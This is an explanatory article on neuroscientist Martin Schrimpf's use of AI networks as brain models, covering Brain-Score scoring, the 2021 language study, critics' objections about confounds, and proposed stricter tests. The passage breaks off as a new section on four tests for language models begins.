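# Martin Schrimpf on what similarity between AI models and the brain means for AI and neuroscience

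## How Schrimpf compares AI models with the brain

Martin Schrimpf is a neuroscientist and computer scientist at EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. He uses artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind image recognition and chatbots, as models of the brain. His two main claims in a September 2025 talk, *Using AI to explain the brain*, were that particular networks predict brain function and human behaviour better than any other model, and that AI researchers can borrow methods from neuroscience for working out what a network's parts do. The first claim is disputed, and The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reported that neuroscientists disagree about whether AI models that predict brain activity will help to explain it.

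Schrimpf studied computing in Munich and Augsburg and co-founded two start-ups along the way. He originally planned a career in the tech industry, according to Quanta Magazine's *How AI Models Are Helping to Understand — and Control — the Brain* (2025). A project with Gabriel Kreiman of Harvard introduced him to brain science. He then took a doctorate at MIT with James DiCarlo, whose laboratory models object recognition in primates, and in 2023 he started the NeuroAI Lab at EPFL. In the EPFL interview *We're building an in-silico replica of the brain*, he called his philosophy "hardcore empiricism", meaning that he cares first about building models that work, even if they look complicated.

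### Brain-Score and the word "alignment"

Schrimpf and others compare models with the brain on a platform called Brain-Score. It began in 2017 as a tool for his doctoral research, and a team at MIT now develops it with EPFL. Researchers upload a vision or language model, and the platform runs it through a set of benchmarks. Each benchmark consists of a dataset from a real experiment, a procedure for running the same experiment on a model, and a metric for comparing the results. Good First Issue's *brain-score repositories*, a directory of open-source code, listed more than 100 benchmarks in June 2026, and researchers have tested thousands of models. Brain-Score pools many experiments because a model can fit one by luck or by design. Schrimpf (2020) and his co-authors argued that models should have to account for many experiments at once, and that no single laboratory could organise this.

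Schrimpf calls models that do well on Brain-Score "aligned", a word that AI researchers use for several different things. In public debate about AI, it usually means value alignment, or whether a system pursues what people intend or value. Brain-Score does not measure this. The owner of a network that predicts the visual cortex very well could still use it for mass surveillance.

Schrimpf says on his website that he aims for networks that match the brain's representations in their internal processing and are "aligned to human behavior in their outputs". The first kind of similarity, brain alignment, is how well a model's internal activity predicts the activity recorded from brains given the same stimuli, or resembles it in structure. The second, behavioural alignment, is how closely the model's choices and errors match those of people or monkeys on the same items. A model can have one without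 much of the other, so *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes requiring both, with the model's activity differing from a brain's by no more than one brain differs from another.

Both are part of the wider question of representational alignment, or how similar the internal representations of any two systems are. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) frames this as whether two perceptual systems apply the same transformation to their inputs. Brain recordings are one way to investigate this.

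According to the same 2024 paper, behavioural scores explained 95% of the variance in Brain-Score's overall average, while neural predictivity explained only 33%. A model's high overall ranking at that time therefore mostly reflected how closely it behaved like a primate.

### From recordings to a score

The computation is easiest to follow in an early benchmark for vision, which *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2019) describes in detail. Monkeys looked at 2,560 images for a tenth of a second each. Each image showed one object pasted onto an unrelated natural background. Electrodes recorded from 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT, two areas in the later part of the ventral visual stream, the chain of brain areas (V1, V2, V4, IT) that supports object recognition. This gives one number for each site and image, the average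 response in a window from 70 to 170 milliseconds.

The researchers then show the same images to a network and record the activity of its units, the simple elements that stand in for neurons. They don't know in advance which units correspond to which electrode, so they fit a linear regression. For each recording site, the regression finds the weighted sum of the units' activity that best matches the site's responses. The researchers fit the weights on 90% of the images, then use them to predict the responses to the remaining 10%. They do this ten times, holding out a different 10% each time. Testing on held-out images is essential because a regression with enough weights can reproduce almost any data it was fitted on.

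The researchers then compute Pearson's correlation between the predicted and recorded responses at each site, which is 1 for a perfect linear match and 0 for none, and take the median over sites. They usually do this for many layers of the network and report the best layer's score, because nobody knows beforehand which layer should resemble V4.

The last step corrects for noise. A neuron does not respond identically to the same picture twice, and scanners and electrodes add errors of their own, so even a perfect model would fall short of a correlation of 1. The best correlation that any model could reach is the noise ceiling. Where the experimenters have shown each stimulus *n* times and averaged the responses, and only the noise differs between showings, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, give it as

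ceiling = √( *S* / (*S* + *N*/*n*) ),

where *S* is the variance that the stimulus causes and *N* the variance of the noise. More repetitions push the ceiling towards 1. The brain score is the model's correlation divided by the ceiling. As the platform's documentation, Brain-Score's *Benchmarks*, has it, a model that reaches 0.8 where the ceiling is also 0.8 gets a score of 1.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model's predictions correlate with the recordings at 0.32 and the ceiling is 0.40. The score is 0.32 / 0.40 = 0.80. The share of variance that a prediction explains is the square of the correlation, so the model explains about 10% of the variation in the raw signal (0.32 squared), not 80%. A perfect model would explain 16% (0.40 squared), and the remaining 84% counts as noise on this benchmark. The model therefore captures 64% of the variation that could be explained.

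Some benchmarks have instead reported the square of the ratio between the raw value and the ceiling. An old Brain-Score manual, a copy of which is on Ecosyste.ms, gives an example with a raw value of 0.428, a ceiling of 0.749 and a final score of 0.326. The ratio is 0.571, and its square is 0.326. The invented model would score 0.64 under that convention, so two published scores are comparable only if they were calculated the same way.

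The ceiling is itself an estimate, and a shaky one. Maier and colleagues, including Schrimpf, point out that researchers often confuse it with the reliability of the data, which is how well one half of the repetitions agrees with the other. Reliability limits explained variance, so its square root limits the correlation. In the invented example, the reliability would be 0.16, and dividing by that instead of the ceiling would give the model an absurd score of 2. Maier and colleagues also find that the usual estimation methods put the ceiling too low, each in different circumstances. One method, for instance, treats all variation between trials as noise. If the "trials" are different people whose brains express the same signal somewhat differently, it counts those real differences as noise. A ceiling that is too low makes models look better than they are. If the true ceiling in the example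 were 0.50, the score would fall from 0.80 to 0.64.

Behavioural benchmarks need a different procedure. In the one Kubilius and colleagues used, 1,472 people saw an image for a tenth of a second and chose which of two objects it had shown. The model's score is how closely its pattern of successes and failures across images correlates with the human pattern. A network that never made a mistake would not get a perfect score, because people make more mistakes on some images than on others.

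### Object recognition and the 70% mark

Schrimpf's view grew out of two findings from his years at MIT, which are best treated as historical background because later work has complicated both. His own laboratory has found that the neural alignment of vision models levels off as the models grow, and other researchers have questioned how much of the language result reflects language.

Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018), in *Brain-Score*, found that vision networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet also tended to have higher brain scores, though none of the networks had been fitted to brain data beyond the final regression. ImageNet is a standard test in which a program sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. In the 2019 paper, the correlation between accuracy and the composite Brain-Score was 0.90 among networks below 70% accuracy, but there was no significant correlation above 70%.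 PNASNet classified 82.9% of the images correctly but ranked thirteenth on the composite. CORnet-S ranked first with an accuracy of 73.1%. It was a much shallower network that Schrimpf's group had designed with the anatomy of the visual stream in mind.

The models ranked similarly when tested against different monkeys. Kubilius and colleagues compared the models' IT scores with their scores on recordings from new animals viewing the same images, and the two correlated at 0.87. The correlation was weaker but still clear, at 0.57, with very different images that showed ordinary photographs instead of pasted objects.

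The meaning of the break at 70% is less clear. The 2018 paper took it as a sign that engineering progress alone would no longer produce better brain models and that guidance from neuroscience was now necessary. The 2019 paper raised a more mundane possible explanation. The researchers had downloaded networks that different teams had trained with different techniques, and some of those techniques preserve ImageNet accuracy but make a network's internal features less useful for other purposes. PNASNet's family was among those affected. Retraining might have changed PNASNet's position in the comparison, so the researchers limited their claims to the particular networks they had tested.

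### The 2021 language study

Vision was a natural place to start because neuroscientists had plenty of data and a fair idea of the anatomy, neither of which they had for language. Evelina Fedorenko, an MIT neuroscientist, studies the language network, the set of brain regions that respond selectively to language. In the video *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf and Fedorenko, 2021), she recalled that she had thought the idea of applying the method to language was "absolutely crazy" and had been certain it would fail.

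*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared 43 language models with three existing sets of brain recordings. The simplest models, called embeddings, assign each word a fixed list of numbers whatever its context. Recurrent networks read a text word by word and keep a running summary. Transformers, the design behind today's chatbots, weigh each word against the others around it. The researchers used the same procedure as in vision, fitting the regression on 80% of the stimuli and testing it on the other 20%. To choose which parts of each person's brain to compare, they used a separate test that finds the areas that respond more to sentences than to strings of nonwords.

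Few of these recordings included repetitions, so the team estimated the ceiling by predicting one participant's responses from those of the others, measuring how accuracy grew as they added participants, and extrapolating to an infinite number of participants. GPT2-xl, the largest version of a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019, had the best overall results.

| Dataset | Recording method | Participants | Material | Ceiling | GPT2-xl, as share of ceiling |
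|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 | fMRI (brain scanner) | 10 | 627 sentences from short passages, read | 0.32 | close to 100% |
| Fedorenko2016 | ECoG (electrodes on the brain) | 5 | 52 sentences, read word by word | 0.17 | close to 100% |
| Blank2014 | fMRI | 5 | stories of about five minutes, heard | 0.20 | 32% |

The two results near 100% made the paper famous. Earlier models had typically reached 30 to 50% of the predictable signal. But the ceilings are low. A correlation of 0.32 corresponds to about a tenth of the variance in the recorded signal, and one of 0.17 to about 3%. For comparison, the paper cites a ceiling of 0.82 for recordings from monkey IT. GPT2-xl therefore predicted nearly all of the predictable signal in these data, which is a weaker result than predicting nearly everything the language network does. The models did less well on the stories, and Schrimpf and his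 colleagues suggested that following a story may require longer stretches of context than the models represented well.

Among the 43 models, those that better predicted the next word in a collection of Wikipedia articles had higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44 averaged over the datasets. For the ECoG data alone, the relation was positive but not significant. Performance on GLUE, a set of other language tests such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another, showed no such link with brain scores. The team concluded that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction in order to extract meaning.

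That is a large conclusion to draw from a correlation of 0.44 across ready-made models that differed in size, design and training data all at once. The authors acknowledged that training many models from scratch on different tasks would have been a cleaner test, but they considered it too expensive.

The same pattern held for reading times. About 180 people had read stories on a screen, pressing a key for each next word, so longer delays showed where they found the text hard. GPT2-xl predicted these reading times close to the ceiling. Models that predicted reading times better also tended to have higher brain scores (a correlation of 0.65) and to be better at next-word prediction (0.67). Schrimpf considered this three-way link between a task, neurons and behaviour the important part, saying in the video that "we don't study neurons for the sake of neurons".

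The oddest result came from untrained models. Schrimpf and colleagues computed brain scores for the same 43 models with their initial, random weights, training only the final regression. Untrained GPT2-xl still averaged about 51% of the ceiling over the three datasets. Training improved scores by 53% on average, though most of the consistent gain was on Pereira2018, and some models scored lower on the other two datasets after training. The size of the internal representation did not explain the untrained models' scores, since a random list of numbers for each word, as long as GPT2-xl's representation but without its structure, stayed below 15%.

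The authors took this as evidence that architecture matters, and they compared a network's design to what evolution supplies and its training to what a child learns. The result also fits poorly with the claim about prediction, because an untrained network has not learned to predict words. Schrimpf has since written that his laboratory traced the untrained models' success to two basic operations, cutting text into word-like pieces and combining those pieces over the context.

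## Schrimpf's case that predictive networks are mechanistic models

A brain score measures prediction, but Schrimpf goes further and concludes that the highest-scoring networks are the leading hypotheses about the brain's mechanisms. *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2020) makes this case at length for vision.

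Schrimpf and his co-authors complained that neuroscientists had studied one visual area or one kind of task at a time, with small models that each fitted a handful of experiments, and hoped that somebody would later join the pieces. They likened this to feeling separate parts of an elephant. For a long time neuroscientists had little choice, because no model could recognise objects in ordinary photographs as well as a monkey. Once deep networks could, Schrimpf and his co-authors proposed starting with a complete model and correcting it wherever experiments contradicted it.

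### What a model has to commit to

In the article, a "neurally mechanistic" model is one made only of artificial neurons and the connections between them. To count as a candidate model of vision, it must also meet three conditions.

The model has to take the same input as the retina, which in practice means the pixels of images and films. A modeller could instead feed in a list of parameters, such as the angle and width of a bar, but that list would grow with every new experiment. Pixels work for nearly all experiments.

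A mechanistic model's internal parts have to approximate those of biological neural networks, and the modeller has to state which parts stand for which brain regions and neurons. Schrimpf and his coauthors argue that because the brain is itself a network of neurons, the most accurate model of this kind must be among all possible artificial neural networks, though it may look very different from today's.

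Finally, the model must be able to attempt the tasks that people and monkeys perform in vision experiments. A network that predicted activity in IT perfectly but could not sort pictures of dogs from pictures of chairs would not qualify.

Modellers using Brain-Score's software must make these choices explicit, specifying which layer is V4, how many pixels make up a degree of the visual field, and how a unit's activity translates into a neuron's firing rate. A researcher can then treat the model much like a laboratory animal, showing it a picture and "recording" from its V4. Each picture yields a definite prediction that data can contradict, which is what Schrimpf and colleagues mean by calling such models falsifiable hypotheses. They wrote that all existing models, including their own, were almost surely wrong in some way.

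The second condition is applied less strictly than it is stated. Because researchers fit the regression and often choose the layer only once they have the recordings, a network can do well with a mapping that nobody specified beforehand. Language models also match the scheme less closely than vision models, since GPT2-xl receives pieces of text rather than light or sound. The article does not require raw sensory input outside vision. A domain is ready for this approach, according to the article, once researchers have clearly defined inputs and behaviours, a reasonable idea of which brain areas are involved, some neural and behavioural data, and a first model whose parts map to those areas and which performs some of the behaviours and predicts some of the data.

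### Accuracy first, theory later

Simplicity is not one of the conditions. The authors wrote that being simple and immediately explainable were "not obvious criteria for something as complex as the brain". In early models of V1, a neuron's response simply depended on how close a line's angle was to the neuron's preferred angle. The authors suspected that these models could stay so simple partly because they had few experiments to account for.

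Their alternative is to reverse-engineer the brain. A modeller changes a network, checks whether its scores rise across many benchmarks, keeps what helped and tries again. The modeller cannot tell from the scores which change to try next. They acknowledged this as an open problem and expected the best models to combine this kind of search with principles from theory.

Modellers may tune their networks to the tests, so the article proposes limiting how often people can submit models and continually adding new benchmarks. But if a model has "overfitted" every experiment in a domain and still predicts the newest one, the authors would declare success. On this view, which the critics reject, a network that predicts everything anyone can measure is the accurate mechanistic model the authors were looking for, and no test remains for it to fail.

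The article uses an example from astronomy to argue that accurate models can come before theory. Johannes Kepler derived his laws of planetary motion from Tycho Brahe's measurements more than 80 years before Isaac Newton published the general laws of physics that explain them. Deep networks might play a similar role in neuroscience to that of Kepler's laws in astronomy. The article mentions an early case in which theorists started with a network model of the retina and reduced it to something simpler.

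Another argument is practical and harder to dispute. Nobody can tell whether neuroscience's existing ideas are enough to explain vision until someone has built them into a full-scale model and tested it on a wide range of data. A small model of V1, for example, may be correct and still leave out most of what matters for recognising a face.

The article predicts that any science of natural intelligence will "move through—but likely not end with" accurate models of this kind, and that theorists will build on them.

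### "I'm betting on this AI modeling approach"

Schrimpf has since put his position more bluntly. He granted in an interview with EPFL that intuitive explanations of cognition are appealing, but said that, given his "hardcore empiricism", he ranks a working model above them. In June 2025, Quanta Magazine asked him how he knows that a match between a network and neural data isn't just a superficial correlation. He replied that one could compare two human brains and find their activity similar, and that his group is essentially doing this with models, using all the data on Brain-Score. If models keep approaching the ceiling on a lot of data, as he thinks they do for vision and language, then he considers them "starting to be aligned".

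The comparison leaves out that two human brains have the same basic anatomy and developed in much the same way, so a researcher who finds similar activity in them already has good reason to expect similar mechanisms. A language model does not share that anatomy or development, and engineers did not build it to explain the brain, as Toneva (2026) notes in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*. Similar activity is therefore the only evidence that the network's mechanisms resemble the brain's. GPT2-xl's 32% on the story recordings was also far below the ceiling.

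Quanta also asked Schrimpf about the criticism that his approach ignores psychological data, and he largely accepted it. He said his group was in many ways "throwing out the classic neuroscience approaches" and building models "where we might not actually understand the internal mechanisms". He described the older methods and his own as different bets about what will work, each with successes and limitations.

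He also told Quanta that human intelligence is "not exclusive to us" but a pattern of information processing that can arise elsewhere. This belief explains why he is relaxed about leaving out biological detail. AI models lack biochemical synapses and most of a cell's machinery, yet they behave in ways that resemble human cognition. But if very different machinery can produce intelligent behaviour, human-like behaviour is weak evidence that a network works as a brain does, so Schrimpf's case depends more on recordings from inside the brain than on behavioural scores.

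### Uses without understanding

The 2020 article lists applications that might need no new theory, "or even 'understanding'", only accurate models. An implant that stimulated the visual cortex might give some blind people back a form of sight, and a model could be used to calculate the complicated patterns of stimulation required. More speculatively, doctors might treat brain disorders by showing patients patterns of light, designed using a model, to shift activity deep in the brain. The article presents this as worth exploring because drugs are hard to target precisely and inserted probes are dangerous.

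Schrimpf told Quanta Magazine that one of his group's dreams is a font for people with dyslexia. Researchers could use a model of a dyslexic reader to look for changes to the text that make it easier to read. A "digital twin" of a depressed patient's brain, a simulation close enough to stand in for it, could help doctors optimise therapy or find the stimulation that would move the brain into a less depressed state. His slides for a September 2025 talk at EPFL included digital twins for treating brain disorders alongside his two scientific claims. He hopes to get close to a digital twin of the brain within a few decades.

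Other groups already use the term "digital twin". Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) describes its model, which predicts the brain's response to almost any sight or sound, as "a digital twin of human neural activity". Researchers at Stanford plan to spend five years collecting data for a digital twin of the human brain, although The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported questions about whether it would be feasible or useful. Predicting how a brain responds to a film is much easier than predicting how one patient's depression responds to treatment.

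Schrimpf told Quanta that people can already do a lot with the brain that no legal framework covers, and that what is already possible is not obvious to policymakers. He said much of the work of making AI safe came only after the public had noticed the technology, and he fears the same will happen here. He has reason to worry about his own programme, because a model that can find stimuli to lift a patient's mood could presumably also find stimuli to lower it.

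### The objection from psychology

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, argued that deep networks account for almost no findings from psychology and are therefore not good models of human object recognition, let alone the best. Much of their criticism concerns what they call prediction-based experiments, the kind Brain-Score relies on, in which researchers show a model many varied images and measure how well it predicts the responses overall. In a controlled experiment, researchers change one thing at a time, such as by replacing photographs with line drawings of the same objects, and see what difference it makes.

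Suppose monkeys recognise zebras by their outline and a network recognises them by their stripes. Ordinary photographs of zebras show both, so the network's activity would predict the monkeys' neurons well. A picture of a striped sofa would reveal the difference, but only if researchers included one and examined that result separately.

Brain-Score did not separate such results, even where the data allowed it. The experimenters behind its main IT benchmark had systematically varied the size, position and orientation of the objects, but the platform combined the results into one number. Another dataset came from a study that compared photographs with line drawings, and Brain-Score averaged over the two. Bowers and colleagues added that the competing models usually differ in architecture, training and much else, so it is seldom possible to tell which feature caused a difference in score.

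Schrimpf replied with DiCarlo, Yamins, Fedorenko and three others in *Let's move forward* (2023). They argued that the critics had attacked the leading models without offering a better one. Classic psychological models each explain one phenomenon, such as a class of illusions, using specially designed stimuli, and the hypotheses they test often cover "a near-zero fraction of image space". Schrimpf and his colleagues doubted that such narrow models would ever add up to a model of vision. They also thought Brain-Score could accommodate the challenge, because researchers should be able to turn any pattern of behaviour into a benchmark.

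They had already begun by building a benchmark from a 2022 study by Baker and Elder, which tested whether networks are as sensitive as people to the overall arrangement of an object's shape. Some networks scored within the noise ceiling of the human data. Two other papers on the critics' list had tested networks without collecting human data for comparison. Three more had measured things such as reaction times, which the networks had no standard way to predict.

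The critics answered in the same journal issue that the reply had not addressed their main point, which was that good predictions may come from confounds such as the zebra's stripes. They denied opposing open benchmarks and said they were building one, MindSet, from controlled experiments. Baker and Elder had already reported that four networks failed their test, including a CORnet from the same family as the network that topped the 2019 ranking. The critics still welcomed the new benchmark, provided that Brain-Score measured whether a model reproduces the effect of each manipulation rather than simply ranking models by overall accuracy. They also named alternative models, including JIM, which recognises only simple line drawings but captures people's sensitivity to how an object's parts fit together. They considered the ability to process photographs a bonus, but thought a model must have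 explanatory power.

Each side has a point that the other did not really answer. JIM cannot take a photograph as input, so it makes no prediction for most of what people see and cannot replace a deep network as a general account of vision. But the lack of a better general model does not show that the networks predict well for the right reason. There is less to argue about in the design of benchmarks. Schrimpf and colleagues had already written in 2020 that a benchmark could contrast particular conditions, so their approach allows a controlled experiment to be scored properly, although the early benchmarks didn't do this.

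### Kepler or Ptolemy

The best-known counterexample to Schrimpf's argument also comes from astronomy. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, recall that Ptolemy accurately predicted the planets' positions using epicycles, or circles moving on circles, although his theory of the heavens was false. They also describe a recent experiment in which researchers trained networks on simulated orbits. The networks predicted the orbits very well but failed at related physics problems, which suggests that they had not learned Newton's laws, even though these laws are simple and had generated every orbit in the training data.

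Kepler's example supports Schrimpf less than it first appears to. Newton could work with Kepler's laws because they were so compact. A network with millions of weights has to be simplified before a theorist can use it in the same way, and the 2020 article did not require models to be simple. An essay in The Transmitter makes a similar point about compression. Drift-diffusion models, in which evidence for a choice builds up until it crosses a threshold, began as accounts of people's decisions and later explained the ramping activity of single neurons. A model that has only memorised which outputs go with which inputs cannot be extended in this way. Kepler's laws also described how planets move without identifying what moves them, so a network comparable to those laws would not yet have supplied the mechanism.

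Serre and Pavlick, both at Brown University, do not discuss Schrimpf in their main text. They critique foundation models, large networks trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. One is Centaur, which predicts people's decisions across hundreds of psychology experiments. In some cases it predicted accurately without any information about the task by relying on regularities in the sequence of choices, which is not how people decide. Centaur learned directly from human choices, whereas the networks in Schrimpf's early studies learned from photographs or text, and brain data entered only in the final regression. Their success is therefore harder to attribute to fitting, though it could still result from a confound.

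"Now there's two things we don't understand instead of one thing," Pavlick told The Brown Daily Herald (2026), meaning the brain and the model. She and Serre propose studying the networks' internal operations and testing whether brains use them too. For example, researchers can push a language model from "good" to its opposite, "bad", by adding a particular direction to its internal activity. If human concepts have a similar geometry, recordings of neural activity should show it. Serre and Pavlick think this work is worthwhile even if the brain turns out to work differently, because it produces hypotheses that experimenters can check. Schrimpf and his co-authors hoped theorists would use their models in a similar way, though Serre and Pavlick would not wait for the models to become accurate first.

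The disagreement continued in an exchange published by *The Journal of Neuroscience* on 11 November 2026, in which Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated whether AI models that predict brain activity will also help to explain it, and whether an explanation requires modelling the body. According to The Transmitter, several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that networks trained on vast amounts of brain data will keep improving. The question about the body also applies to Schrimpf's conditions, which fix a model's input at the retina and its output at a response in an experiment, but do not require the model to move its eyes and so change its next visual input.

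### Two meanings of "mechanistic"

Much of the disagreement comes from two uses of the word "mechanistic". The 2020 article uses it to describe what a model consists of, which is artificial neurons and connections that the modeller has assigned to brain regions. Serre and Pavlick use it for an explanation that identifies the parts and operations producing a behaviour. Someone who owns a working clock has a mechanism in the first sense, even if they don't know which wheel drives the minute hand. To explain another clock with it, they would also have to know that both clocks have the same wheels inside, not just that they keep the same time.

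Any artificial neural network has the first kind of mechanism because it consists of artificial neurons. This is true of untrained GPT2-xl, and even of a network that predicts nothing. Calling a high-scoring network "neurally mechanistic" therefore adds no information beyond its score, and the critics can accept the label without conceding anything. Schrimpf, in turn, has said that he may not understand how his models work inside. The two sides disagree less on both points than their exchanges suggest.

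Schrimpf and his critics still disagree about strategy. He would build accurate models now and leave the theory for later, while they want explanation to guide the building from the start. No definition can settle which strategy is better, but laboratories can pursue both. They also disagree about a question of fact, whether a high-scoring network and the brain carry out the same operations. The two might do so even if nobody understood either. A high brain score is some evidence that they do, but it is weak wherever a confound could have produced the same score. Controlled images give a stronger test, as do experiments in which researchers disturb the model and the brain in the same way and compare the effects. The 2020 article already suggested adding benchmarks based on stimulation and lesions.

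The medical uses depend on this question of fact more than the phrase "without understanding" implies. A doctor may not need to know how a digital twin of a depressed patient works, but treatment is meant to put the brain into a new state, perhaps one that the twin's training data never covered. A twin that matched the patient's earlier scans for the wrong reasons could then recommend the wrong stimulation.

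## Whether a high brain score shows a shared mechanism

The best-known result of the 2021 language study came from recordings with a confound of the kind Bowers and colleagues had warned about. GPT2-xl came close to 100% of the noise ceiling on Pereira2018, an fMRI dataset in which people read passages of three or four sentences and the scanner took one image after each sentence. Schrimpf's team assigned the sentences to training and test sets at random, so sentences from the same passage often ended up in both sets. Scans taken close together resemble each other whatever the person is reading. A regression can therefore score well by identifying which passage a test sentence came from and predicting something close to the neighbouring scans.

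### Confounds in the language data

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) measured how much this mattered in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* Idan Blank, one of the senior researchers, had also worked on the 2021 study. The team built a predictor that contains no language. It gives each sentence a code that overlaps with the codes of nearby sentences in the same passage but not with those of sentences in other passages.

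With shuffled sentences, these codes predicted brain activity better than GPT2-xl in both of the dataset's experiments. They accounted for about 82% of the variance that GPT2-xl explained in the first experiment, which had nine participants, and about 63% in the second, which had six. When the team kept whole passages together, the ranking of GPT2-xl's layers roughly reversed. The middle layers went from the worst scores to the best, and the correlation between the old and new layer scores was −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other. The shuffled scores were therefore a poor guide to which layer most resembles the brain.

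Feghhi and colleagues then used whole passages to examine untrained networks, which had scored surprisingly high in 2021. Two simple features of a sentence, its word count and its position in the passage, predicted the scans better than any combination that included untrained GPT2-xl. After they corrected for the number of tests, adding the network did not significantly improve the prediction for any voxel, the small block of tissue that a scanner measures as one unit.

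They also worked out why a random network carries this information. One of GPT2's operations turns inputs that average zero into outputs that average slightly more than zero. The researchers add up the outputs for every word in a sentence, so longer sentences produce larger sums. The information about position comes from the codes that GPT2 adds to its input to mark word order. These codes are random before training but the same for every passage.

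Schrimpf's laboratory has a more favourable explanation for why untrained models align with the brain. In *Brain-Like Language Processing via a Shallow Untrained Multihead Attention Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) tested the transformer's components on five brain datasets. Tokenization, which cuts up the text, and attention, which combines the pieces, produced most of the untrained models' alignment. The team built a small network with random weights, called SUMA, from these two components. They compared only SUMA's "language units" with the brain, and chose those units using the same sentences-and-nonwords test that researchers use to locate a person's language network. These units also reproduced some classic findings, such as a stronger response to differences in words than to differences in grammar.

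The two explanations are partly compatible. A network that aggregates pieces of text usually also retains some information about how many there were, so SUMA may show which components raise the score, while Feghhi and colleagues show what information those components supply. Their simpler explanation is enough for Pereira2018, but sentence length cannot so easily explain SUMA's match with the classic experiments, which typically compare strings of equal length. Even there, a tokenizer cuts made-up words into more pieces than familiar ones, which gives even a random network a way to tell them apart.

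The critics extended their analysis to many more models and datasets in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026). On the datasets they examined, position and the rate at which words arrive fully accounted for the scores of untrained models, and scored about as well as trained models. Hadidi and colleagues noted that many studies in the field avoid these pitfalls. *Open reviews* (2025), a public commentary on the preprint, also limits the problem to "a particular thread of papers", though that thread includes the 2021 study.

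In the 2024 analysis, sentence length, position and a fixed list of numbers for each word explained most of trained GPT2-xl's score on Pereira2018. Word senses and sentence structure explained a small additional amount. Only that addition might reflect how people combine words into meanings, and it is much smaller than one would expect from "nearly 100%".

### Word length in the auditory cortex

A confound can remain even when the data are split properly. Language models trained only on text can predict activity in the auditory cortex. Toneva and her group traced this to word length. Words with more letters tend to have more speech sounds, so a model that encodes the letters can predict activity in a brain area that tracks the sounds. When the group disrupted a model's information about word length, it could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex.

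Toneva writes that they caught the error only because neuroscientists already understand the auditory cortex fairly well. Nobody understands the language network as well, so a similar error there could go unnoticed for years.

Her solution is to treat AI models as "model organisms", like mice or fruit flies. Nobody designed a fruit fly to test a theory of the brain, and biologists have to find out how it works before they can learn anything general from it. In the word-length experiment, for example, researchers found a piece of information inside the network, removed it, and checked whether the prediction still held. Schrimpf's 2020 article instead treats the network as the hypothesis.

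Toneva would also change the model itself. Her group further trains a language model on brain recordings from people doing something natural, such as listening to an audiobook, a method she calls brain-tuning. The tuned models predict the responses of new people to new stories, and they use more than word length to do it. Their predictions are better, but training on brain data should improve a network's predictions of brain data whether or not it works as a brain does. Researchers would still have to examine the tuned network's internal workings to find out whether it does.

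### When many models score the same

Even without a confound, a score may not distinguish between models. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) compared trained vision networks of very different design on monkey recordings from Brain-Score, and their scores had a standard deviation below 0.03. The exception was V1, where networks built with known properties of V1 scored significantly higher than the rest.

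The regression is partly responsible, because it can produce the same prediction from very different combinations of units. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) describes an extreme case where one network has a single unit that behaves exactly like a neuron, while another spreads the same information over all its units. Both networks give identical predictions of the neuron's response to every image. Limiting the regression to a few units generally separated trained networks from random ones more clearly.

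Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether the usual way of comparing models can identify the model that produced a set of judgements. They fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgements about which of three objects was the odd one out, then had each model in turn generate artificial judgements. The comparison picked out the correct model less than 80% of the time, even with millions of judgements. The data were behavioural, but the method was the same kind of flexible linear fit used for brain scores. In real experiments, the right model may not even be among the candidates.

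One response, proposed in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, is to require more than a high score, so that a model must differ from a brain no more than brains differ from each other. To test this, researchers choose a measure of similarity and compute the distance between every pair of animals or people, then the distance between the model and each individual. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets of distances and the model's distances are not systematically larger. Its behaviour must also pass a similar comparison.

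A fairly ordinary network came close to this standard for neural activity on the monkey recordings behind Brain-Score's early IT benchmark. The paper concludes that neuroscientists need new benchmarks more than small gains on old ones. The noise ceiling, the usual alternative, is not a reliable endpoint either, because Maier and colleagues found that it can be underestimated.

The NeuroAI Turing Test is weak when there are few animals, because it is then easy to find no difference. Two monkeys, for example, give only one pair to compare. The result also depends on the measure, which the paper lets the researcher choose.

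In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) applied the standard to 47 vision models, and then a stricter version of it. They used data from ten people who had watched more than 1,000 three-second video clips in a scanner. With linear regression, the best models predicted a person's activity at least as well as another person's brain did in almost all of the visual regions tested. These models had learned in very different ways. V-JEPA 2 had learned by filling in missing parts of videos, CLIP by matching images with text, and VGGT by working out the three-dimensional layout of scenes.

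The additional test concerns how each brain region relates to the others. Activity in one person's V1 predicts activity in some regions of another person's brain better than in others. This profile was very similar from person to person but different for each region, so a model layer that stands in for V1 should have V1's profile. To compare profiles, Höfling and colleagues mainly used representational similarity analysis, which involves no regression. It tests whether clips that produce similar activity in a brain region also do so in the model.

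Every model fell short of the agreement between people. V-JEPA 2 ranked first overall but matched most regions' profiles poorly, so requiring both a good score and a good profile eliminated it for most regions. The profile matters because features become more complex along the visual stream, so a faithful model of V1 should not predict later areas as well as it predicts V1. A layer that does may be useful for prediction, but it is a poor candidate for a model of V1. The test still compares activity, though, so a network could reproduce all the relations between regions using different computations from the brain's.

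### No language model passes four tests

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, set four requirements for language models:

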